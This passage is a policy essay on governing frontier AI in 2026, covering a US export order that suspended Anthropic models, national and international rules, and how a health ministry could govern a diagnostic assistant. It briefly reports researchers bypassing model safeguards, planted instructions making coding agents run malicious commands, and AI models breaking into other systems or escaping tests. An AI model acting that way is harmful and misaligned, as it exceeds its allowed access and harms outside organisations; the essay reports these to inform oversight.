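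Amazon researchers then bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. As worded, the order also applied to British staff at AISI, who had been testing Fable 5 a few weeks earlier.

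The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds:

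- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees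 in Canada sued to overturn the order. The courts may never settle the question, because the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

Foreign politicians mostly responded by calling for alternatives to American models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from Europe. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries can unplug infrastructure they control. The German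 MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

These plans would take years. In early June the European Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years, but it had not confirmed how to finance its wider technology package. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better to develop smaller, more efficient models than to try to match American ones. Smaller models would help a hospital whose needs they can meet, but not a security team that needs the strongest model available to find flaws before attackers do.

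On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version the public had used.

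The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait for Mythos 5 because the company was still discussing wider access with the government. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

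In his PassBlue essay, Accascina presents the release to about a hundred American institutions as the latest development, but Fable 5 had already been back on sale worldwide for several days when the essay appeared on 6 July. This weakens his example. His broader point about dependence on Washington still holds, because American officials decided who lost access and who got it back first, and they can do so again.

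It is hard to judge whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and it says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders have mostly the company's account.

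The suspension did lead to one safety improvement, a new Anthropic classifier (an automated filter) that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. A regulator with an ordinary power to require repairs might have obtained the same fix without cutting off every customer.

### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that companies can no longer realistically refuse such requests because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that secret rules would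 let a president favour political allies or companies in which his family had invested.

The timing supports the argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI received the request two weeks after Anthropic's suspension, but it was already working with the government and might have agreed anyway. The term "de facto licensing" also overstates how settled the arrangement is. Under a licensing system, a developer would normally know which models need approval, what tests they must pass and how to appeal. The American arrangement depends on an unpublished framework and on an export-control power that the courts might not uphold.

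Neither the Center nor Anthropic opposes all government power to stop a release. The Center wants Congress to set limits on any such power, including disclosure and judicial review. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Their dispute with the administration is mainly about who sets the rules and whether anyone outside the executive can check how officials apply them.

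### Britain, the EU and California

Britain's AISI probably has more experience examining frontier models than any other government body outside the United States, but it cannot require a developer to submit one, as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 showed. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a similar institute, according to the research organisation LawAI. The new institute can hire good testers, but it will still have to persuade American companies to give it access to their models.

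The EU has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any provider that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based.

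The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU can use these powers to keep a model out, but not to make anyone supply one. They did not help European customers in June, when an American order had made the model unavailable.

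In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers some models that are not sold outside the company. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

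California's law mainly requires companies to disclose their safety plans and penalizes them for misrepresenting those plans. The state doesn't test the models or approve their release. A developer with a weak plan could still comply, as long as it described the plan honestly and followed it.

### China

China already had binding rules on release when the United States adopted its voluntary framework. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The assessment is largely about prohibited content, such as political material. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore give the state a lot of control over chatbots but are much less suited to finding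 dangerous capabilities in internal models.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

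The Chinese draft does not cover remote access, which the American letter of June treated as an export. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model as a service, but they would still depend on a supplier abroad. Neither the Chinese draft nor the American framework covers published weights. The American framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, does not restrict them after release.

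### Groups of states

Several groups of countries also deal with frontier models or their supply chain, but none can require a developer to open a model for inspection.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods and run joint testing exercises, which can make their results more consistent. Each institute has to negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models, because membership doesn't provide it.

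In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under its reporting framework, companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Tanner and colleagues report that the framework was updated in May 2026. G7 leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lunch at their Évian summit in June, but the leaders' summit texts did not mention the process.

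The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals. Its declaration is non-binding. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The controls on Fable 5 were still in force at the time and applied to citizens of both old and new partners, so membership did not protect access to the model, though it may help a country get chips.

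China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. It might give members better access to Chinese technology, but nothing in that description suggests they could inspect Chinese laboratories.

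The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to a shared commitment on testing. It began on 9 November 2026 with six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. More signatories had joined by 23 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the initial signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The initial signatories did not include Google, Meta or the two main host states, the United States and China.

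### What an outside country can learn and refuse

Before a model arrives, a government outside these arrangements can read what developers publish for other regulators, including the safety frameworks and release reports that California requires, training data summaries for the EU, and answers under the Hiroshima framework. AISI also publishes some of its findings. A health ministry could use these documents to learn which dangers a developer looked for and what safeguards it added.

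Most of this information comes from the developer, and the ministry could do little to check it before release. It would not see the confidential documentation that the European Commission can demand, or the classified American assessments. In his PassBlue essay, Accascina asks why only Britain and the United States should have the reassurance of government testing. Both countries rely on voluntary access, however, so they have less reassurance than he implies.

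After release, the ministry can test a closed model as an ordinary customer. It can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly by running it on its own machines, but by then anyone else can download the model too.

Governments have more power to refuse a model than to inspect it. They can ban a service, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, or keep it out of hospitals and ministries. The threat of a ban can persuade a developer to make changes or hand over information. A small country has less bargaining power than the EU, though, because the developer loses little by leaving. A ban is hard to enforce against open-weight models, since people can download copies from elsewhere. It also doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using a model to attack the country's banks.

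If the host state or the developer switches off a closed model, users in other countries lose access to it, and their governments cannot prevent this, whatever their laws require. A country can prepare by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model will probably be some months behind the best closed models.

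## How the deployment and use of AI can be governed

Any country can govern how its own hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, even if no developer has an office there. Most of the information it needs is local, such as which languages patients speak and how many doctors are available. It also needs some facts from the developer, which are much harder to get.

Suppose a health ministry in a low-income country wants a diagnostic assistant for nurses in rural clinics. A nurse would type in a patient's symptoms in a local language, and the assistant would suggest diagnoses and recommend whether to send the patient to a hospital. A local software company has built the product on a foreign developer's frontier model, so every question goes to that developer's servers. The government can choose from eight main kinds of measure.

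| Measure | Who carries it out | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a particular use | Legislature and regulator | Which uses are unacceptable and how to detect them |
| Sector rules | Health regulator | The product's medical task and evidence that it performs it safely |
| Impact assessment | Ministry, before it buys | Who might suffer harm and where patients' data will go |
| Procurement conditions | Ministry's buyers and lawyers | Test results, the supplier's terms and the model version |
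| Human oversight | Nurses and doctors | Which answers are most likely to be wrong |
| Liability | Courts and insurers | Who did what, and what caused the injury |
| Monitoring after release | Clinics, ministry and supplier | Errors, patients' outcomes and changes to the model |
| Investment in skills and institutions | Government, universities and funders | Shortages of staff, training, data and connections |

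### Bans and sector rules

A ban works best when inspectors can recognise the forbidden use. A health ministry might forbid an AI assistant to change a prescription without a clinician's approval, and check compliance by examining the software's permissions. Stopping nurses from consulting an ordinary chatbot on their own phones would be much harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. It also cites a survey of European secondary schools in which 16% banned AI and 38% set rules for it, while 31% of students used it to produce complete solutions.

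Sector rules build on the checks that a health regulator already applies to medical products. A narrow system that reads retinal photographs fits these checks well because the regulator can test it on its one task. The ministry's assistant is harder to approve because its underlying model can answer almost any question.

Regulators can also draw the categories too broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that tasks within one "high-risk" field can differ more than the fields themselves do. A clinic's AI assistant, for example, might both transcribe handwritten records and suggest diagnoses. A regulator could set light rules for transcription and strict ones for diagnosis.

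### Before the ministry buys

In an impact assessment, the ministry works out who the plan could harm and how, while it can still change or cancel it. It would ask where patients' data goes, whether the assistant works for children, and what happens when the connection fails. UNESCO publishes assessment tools for governments, and the Panel mentions a method that draws on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. The Panel adds that many AI governance frameworks don't explicitly consider children, so a ministry that copied one could overlook a large share of its patients.

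When a ministry buys an AI product from a local company that uses a foreign developer's model, it has the most influence over the company before it signs the contract. It can ask for the right to run its own tests, notice before the model changes, copies of all logs, and help with moving to another product. Securing the same things by law might take years. But the company can promise only what the developer has promised it. If the developer reserves the right to change the model at any time, the company can't honestly guarantee a fixed version. The ministry's lawyers therefore need to read both the ministry's contract and the company's contract with the developer.

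The ministry should also tell the public which AI systems it has bought. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep public registers of the AI systems their governments use, with risk scores and contact details, according to the think tank Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A patient who suspected a mistake could use such a register to find out which system the clinic had used and whom to call.

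### Testing in local languages

A good English score is a poor guide to how the assistant will perform in a language with few written texts for a model to learn from. The Panel gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes", and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A nurse who reads only the translation might not notice the error.

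The ministry needs many test cases to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose clinicians try 300 typical cases in one language and find no such mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 1%. If clinics handle 200,000 consultations a year in that language, up to 2,000 could involve a dangerous mistake. Testing 3,000 cases without finding one lowers that limit to about 200 consultations, but the ministry has to pay clinicians to write and mark ten times as many cases, and to repeat the work for each additional language.

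Testers also have to check the safeguards in each language. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in such "low-resource" languages than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local forms of misuse. For example, a filter trained on American bank fraud may miss an East African mobile money scam written in a local language. To test the health assistant, testers could ask the same dangerous questions about overdoses in English and in each local language, then compare the answers.

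If the assistant reads referral letters, testers should hide instructions in some of them. Attackers have planted instructions in documents that widely used AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

### Human review

Few rural clinics could have a doctor check every answer, even if the ministry wanted this. In a clinic with 60 patients a day, five minutes of review per patient would take five hours. A tired doctor might approve most answers without reading them properly. The Panel finds that adding a human reviewer, whether at the end or at every step, doesn't automatically improve results. It recommends assigning people to cases that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of local context.

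The ministry can't rely on the assistant's tone to find the uncertain cases, because language models can be fluent and confident when they are wrong. It could require doctors to review fixed categories, such as infants, chest pain and any new prescription, along with a random sample of everything else. The random sample would catch errors that nobody expected. If doctors reviewed a fifth of the cases, the work would take one hour a day instead of five.

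Laws can discourage partial review of automated decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a law distinguishes only between "fully automated" decisions and all others, a clinic with well-designed partial review may face the same paperwork as one with no review.

### Incidents, liability and withdrawal

For each serious error, the clinic should record the question, the answer, the model version, what the nurse did and what happened to the patient. The ministry can then compare clinics to see whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern. It can't rely on public databases for this because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, and a mistranslation in a remote clinic will rarely reach a newspaper.

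The same log helps a court decide who should pay. If the assistant tells a nurse to send home a child with meningitis, the cause may be a typing error, a bad translation, the model itself or the ministry's failure to train the nurse. Uncertainty about causes is one of the main weaknesses of liability, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. But clear rules can encourage adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones in the United States, where registrations and pilot certificates rose quickly after the aviation regulator set such rules in 2016.

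The ministry also has to plan how to stop using the assistant. It could name an official with the authority to switch it off, decide in advance which errors would justify doing so, and keep paper guidelines in every clinic as a backup. Nurses should occasionally work a day without the assistant so that they stay familiar with the paper guidelines.

### What the ministry cannot inspect or change

Even a careful health ministry would have very little control over a foreign model. It can't see the training data, so it doesn't know whether the developer used medical records from patients like its own. It also can't tell whether the model has memorised published exam questions, which would make its scores overstate its medical ability, so the ministry should write its own test cases and keep them private.

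The developer also sets the model's safeguards. A rule designed for consumers might make the model refuse a nurse's legitimate question about poisoning. The local company can add its own instructions and filters, but it can't change the developer's rules.

Unannounced updates could make earlier test results obsolete. The ministry can detect large changes by running the same private test cases every week. With 500 cases, it would easily notice a fall in accuracy from 93% to 85%, but it would struggle to distinguish a one-point fall from random variation. The tests could also miss a new, rare error.

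Finally, the ministry can't guarantee continued access. When an American order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no customer's contract could keep it running. The ministry could avoid both silent updates and sudden loss of access by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It would then have to maintain the servers and watch for misuse itself, and it usually still wouldn't see the training data.

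### How local conditions change the results

An accurate diagnosis helps only if the patient can get treatment. India's AI eye screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to follow up. If half of the patients whom the ministry's assistant refers can't reach a hospital, they gain little from its accuracy. The Panel generally finds measurable health benefits where referral routes, clinical capacity and follow-up care were already in place and translation was reliable.

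Evidence from one setting may not apply in another. Health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, while later studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. Neither result shows that patients do better when the tool relies on translation, which is what a health ministry needs to know. The Panel also describes an assistant in a national health app that was 93% accurate at deciding how urgently patients needed care, while a similar foreign product was 85% accurate, a difference of 800 errors per 10,000 patients.

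The design of an AI product also affects how well people learn. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave guided hints improved it by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, and the guided tutor reduced this harm. Nurses might lose skills in the same way, so the ministry should sometimes test their diagnoses without the assistant.

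The Panel similarly argues that the same technology affects jobs differently under different institutions. It cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The argument may well be right, but the comparison is weak support for it because the American figure covers one young age group and the Danish finding is much broader. A fall among young workers could disappear in an average over a whole workforce.

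Governments can change some of these conditions by paying for training, data and hospital capacity. They also need staff to enforce their rules. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said at a February 2026 session that regulations are not put into practice without dedicated agencies to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A small team that can test models in the country's languages may be more useful to the health ministry than another set of principles.

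### The case for resilience

The best argument for concentrating on use is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A government that tried to control every model at a given level of capability would have to supervise more developers each year, and smaller ones.

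Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from AI capabilities that already exist and are already available. They trace harm through five steps: development, diffusion (the capability reaches users), use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three:

- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use harder or more costly. A hospital could keep its staff's contact details off the internet so that criminals can't easily send them convincing fake messages.
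- **Defence** stops the use from causing the initial harm. The hospital could train staff to recognise such messages and let very few people open sensitive records.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The hospital could keep backup systems and compensate patients.

They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, not a replacement for them. They compare this combination to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that still happens.

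Narayanan and Kapoor go further and oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that a developer can't foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, so the people closest to each use should do more to protect against harm. Restrictions on models also create a single point of failure, because one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat them.

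In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of the internet to argue for strengthening defenses rather than restricting access to AI. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but governments didn't restrict access to computers. Instead, companies wrote safer browsers and operating systems, installed patches faster and paid people to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan think a similar approach would work for biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

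Critics of restrictions also consider them unfair, because a ban on a model burdens its developer and all its honest users to stop a few criminals, while a protective measure such as a hospital's backup system takes nothing away from anyone.

### Harms that arrive too early or too fast

Some harms happen before there is any use to regulate. For example, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A health ministry could not have prevented this through procurement conditions or human review. The victims could have had better computer security, a form of resilience, but only the developer and its testing partner could have fixed the faulty test.

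Criminals can also adopt AI faster than hospitals can. Kapoor and Narayanan argue elsewhere that AI will affect jobs slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work. They concede that this delay doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker can skip those steps. They expect danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that have weak defences.

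AI has already helped some defenders a great deal. The Panel reports that after Mozilla began using advanced models to find security bugs in its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 of them in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla has skilled engineers who can repair the code, but a rural hospital depends on someone else to write the repair and on its own staff to install it. An attacker abroad can strike before the repair is installed.

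Institutions often take much longer than that to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known, and admit that AI could create problems faster than society can solve them. If the damage were permanent, adapting later would not undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow government, at least in the United States, and agree that the federal government there has done too little. The problem is probably worse in poorer countries, which the Panel considers especially vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage.

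These weaknesses are a reason to combine adaptation with controls on development. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release frontier models in stages so that society has more time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could also give defenders more time, though they think restrictions provide a few months at most. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a government should sacrifice for those months. The value of the extra time depends on whether hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems.

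### What buyers can demand

A buyer can sometimes influence a developer it has no power to regulate. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency. She agreed and said this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

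Such a clause would be fairly easy to carry out for a closed model. The developer could suspend all accounts in Barbados when an authorised official asked, much as it can already suspend a single customer. The health ministry could use this if an update made the assistant dangerous. The companies that signed the Paris Call have promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but this doesn't give Barbados the right to request a shutdown.

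A national cut-off would not stop an attacker from using the same model in another country. Only the developer or its host government could do that. In July 2026, some American lawmakers proposed letting their government order dangerous AI tools turned off quickly, as Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports. Nobody can turn off an open-weight model in this way once people have downloaded it.

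Mottley also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A sales contract would help only if the bank or the government had bought something from that laboratory. Otherwise the bank would need a court that could hear the case and reach the laboratory's assets. Barbados could require every laboratory to accept its courts' authority over liability claims as a condition of selling there.

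Emmanuel Macron proposed using market access more broadly. In a video message to the same summit, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. According to allAfrica, he wanted companies to accept its principles before entering a market. This would give a voluntary text some force, but the initial signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", so a developer could agree to the principles and change very little. Governments would have to turn them into specific requirements, such as a named test and a deadline. Some proposals for international oversight would also enforce certification by restricting trade.

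### When a small market has enough leverage

A developer will usually accept a condition if the profit it expects from the market exceeds the cost of complying. A small country therefore has the best chance of securing conditions that cost the developer little, such as an emergency cut-off, notice of updates and copies of logs. These cost even less if the developer already provides them to larger customers. Access to training data or a separate version of the model would cost far more, and the developer might also worry that other countries would ask for the same.

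Countries can gain leverage over an AI developer by making the same demand. Suppose an independent audit costs the developer $5 million a year, and each of three countries brings it $2 million a year in profit. If each country threatens to leave on its own, the developer will let it go. If one audit satisfies all three, the developer would lose $6 million by refusing and $5 million by agreeing. If each country insists on its own audit, the total cost rises to $15 million and the countries lose their leverage.

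Shared tests matter more to small countries than to large ones. At the Digital Watch session, Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that smaller states should invest in rigorous testing and cooperate on compatible safety standards. Guterres similarly argued in a July 2026 speech published by the United Nations that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on tests, ways to measure risk and who is responsible.

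A buyer also needs a realistic alternative. If the health ministry could switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, the supplier has to take its demands seriously. The supplier has less reason to do so if nurses already depend on the assistant and have no backup, because the ministry is then unlikely to leave. Suppliers can also turn to other markets, and CFG says that deployment is moving to less regulated places as the EU's AI Act takes effect.

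Bargaining with a developer can't protect even a large group of buyers from the host government's orders. A developer that had promised uninterrupted service to fifty countries would still have had to obey the American order of June 2026. Buyers can bargain with the developer over notice, tests and a way to switch the model off, but they need an agreement with the host state to protect their supply. CFG also points out that rules on applications can't cover the companies that control chip production.

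## The United Nations: from capacity-building to a call for oversight of advanced models

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the Assembly is a natural place for countries without frontier developers to seek an agreement with those that have them. Until 2026, though, UN texts on AI dealt mostly with spreading its benefits and helping governments use it well. The table applies the three-part test (who should act, at what stage, and with what force) to the main texts.

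| Text | Who should act | Stage | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Mainly states | Mostly use, with one clause on testing before deployment | Non-binding |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Mainly states | Preparation for use | Non-binding |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 | UN and states | Mostly shared knowledge and capacity | Expert advice |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | States, UN and companies | Mostly use, with one clause on model training | Non-binding |
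| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | UN officials, experts and states | Evidence and discussion about all stages | Creates two bodies, but no duties for developers |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | States | All stages, including evaluation of advanced models | Proposal |

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. In most of its paragraphs, the Assembly asks states to close digital divides, write national rules and protect human rights. In the strictest, it makes a demand-side request, calling on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

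One paragraph encourages measures to identify, evaluate, test and reduce risks while developers are still designing a system and "prior to the deployment and use" of it. It predates Accascina's essay by more than two years, so he wasn't quite right to see "a single posture" in all the UN's output. But the paragraph places few demands on anyone. It doesn't say who should do the testing or set a threshold for which models need it, and a state is free to decide that a company's own tests are enough.

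China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. It promotes capacity-building through training, technical assistance, joint research and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms, and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China had an obvious interest in that last provision, because American export controls prevented its companies from buying the best chips. The provision bears on the supply side, but a state that followed it would loosen controls on chips rather than add oversight of the models trained on them.

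Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and neither creates a body to check what states do.

### Why the advisory body stopped short of an agency

In October 2023, Guterres convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes the problem partly in supply-side terms. It warns that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs, and that decision-makers are not held accountable for developing systems they don't understand. It also argues that countries cannot leave AI development to "the whims of markets alone".

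The recommendations are much milder than this diagnosis. The experts proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The standards exchange would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. This could help a tester choose a method, but it wouldn't give the tester access to a laboratory. States could voluntarily report serious AI incidents to each other through the dialogue.

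The body also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. Its members thought states might eventually need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Until then, they preferred a "light, agile structure". They expected the panel and the dialogue to help states notice when they needed something stronger, though they admitted that waiting for a threat to appear could leave too little time to respond.

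So the decision was mainly about timing, and circumstances seem to have changed in the two years since. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test, according to a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI (Aguirre, 2026). This is close to the kind of event that the advisory body thought might justify reopening the question, although one escape from a test doesn't prove that AI is uncontrollable.

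There was also a political reason to start small. The body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries were parties to all of them. An agency designed in 2024 would have reflected the views of the few governments that already had AI policies and staff to negotiate them. Starting with a dialogue could bring in the others first, though it also means that the UN gains members for the discussion long before it gains any power over models.

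### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, a few days after the advisory body published its report. They committed to creating the scientific panel and the dialogue but did not take up the idea of an agency. They also asked Guterres to develop voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

The Compact does call on technology companies to counter harms such as hate speech and discrimination in AI-generated content, and its suggested measures include the "incorporation of safeguards into artificial intelligence model training processes". Training is on the supply side, and the request goes directly to companies instead of through governments. But the request concerns harmful content, not a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or evade its developer's control. Companies that ignore it face no penalty, and nobody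 is responsible for checking whether they comply.

In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution assigns work to UN officials and experts, so it has more practical effect than the 2024 resolutions.

States also narrowed the advisory body's plan for the Dialogue. They chose to meet once a year instead of twice. The purpose quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, with a view to supporting the Sustainable Development Goals and "closing the digital divides between and within countries". The advisory body had also wanted states to share incidents there, which this statement of purpose omits.

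### How the Scientific Panel works

The Panel has 40 members. Guterres proposed them after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

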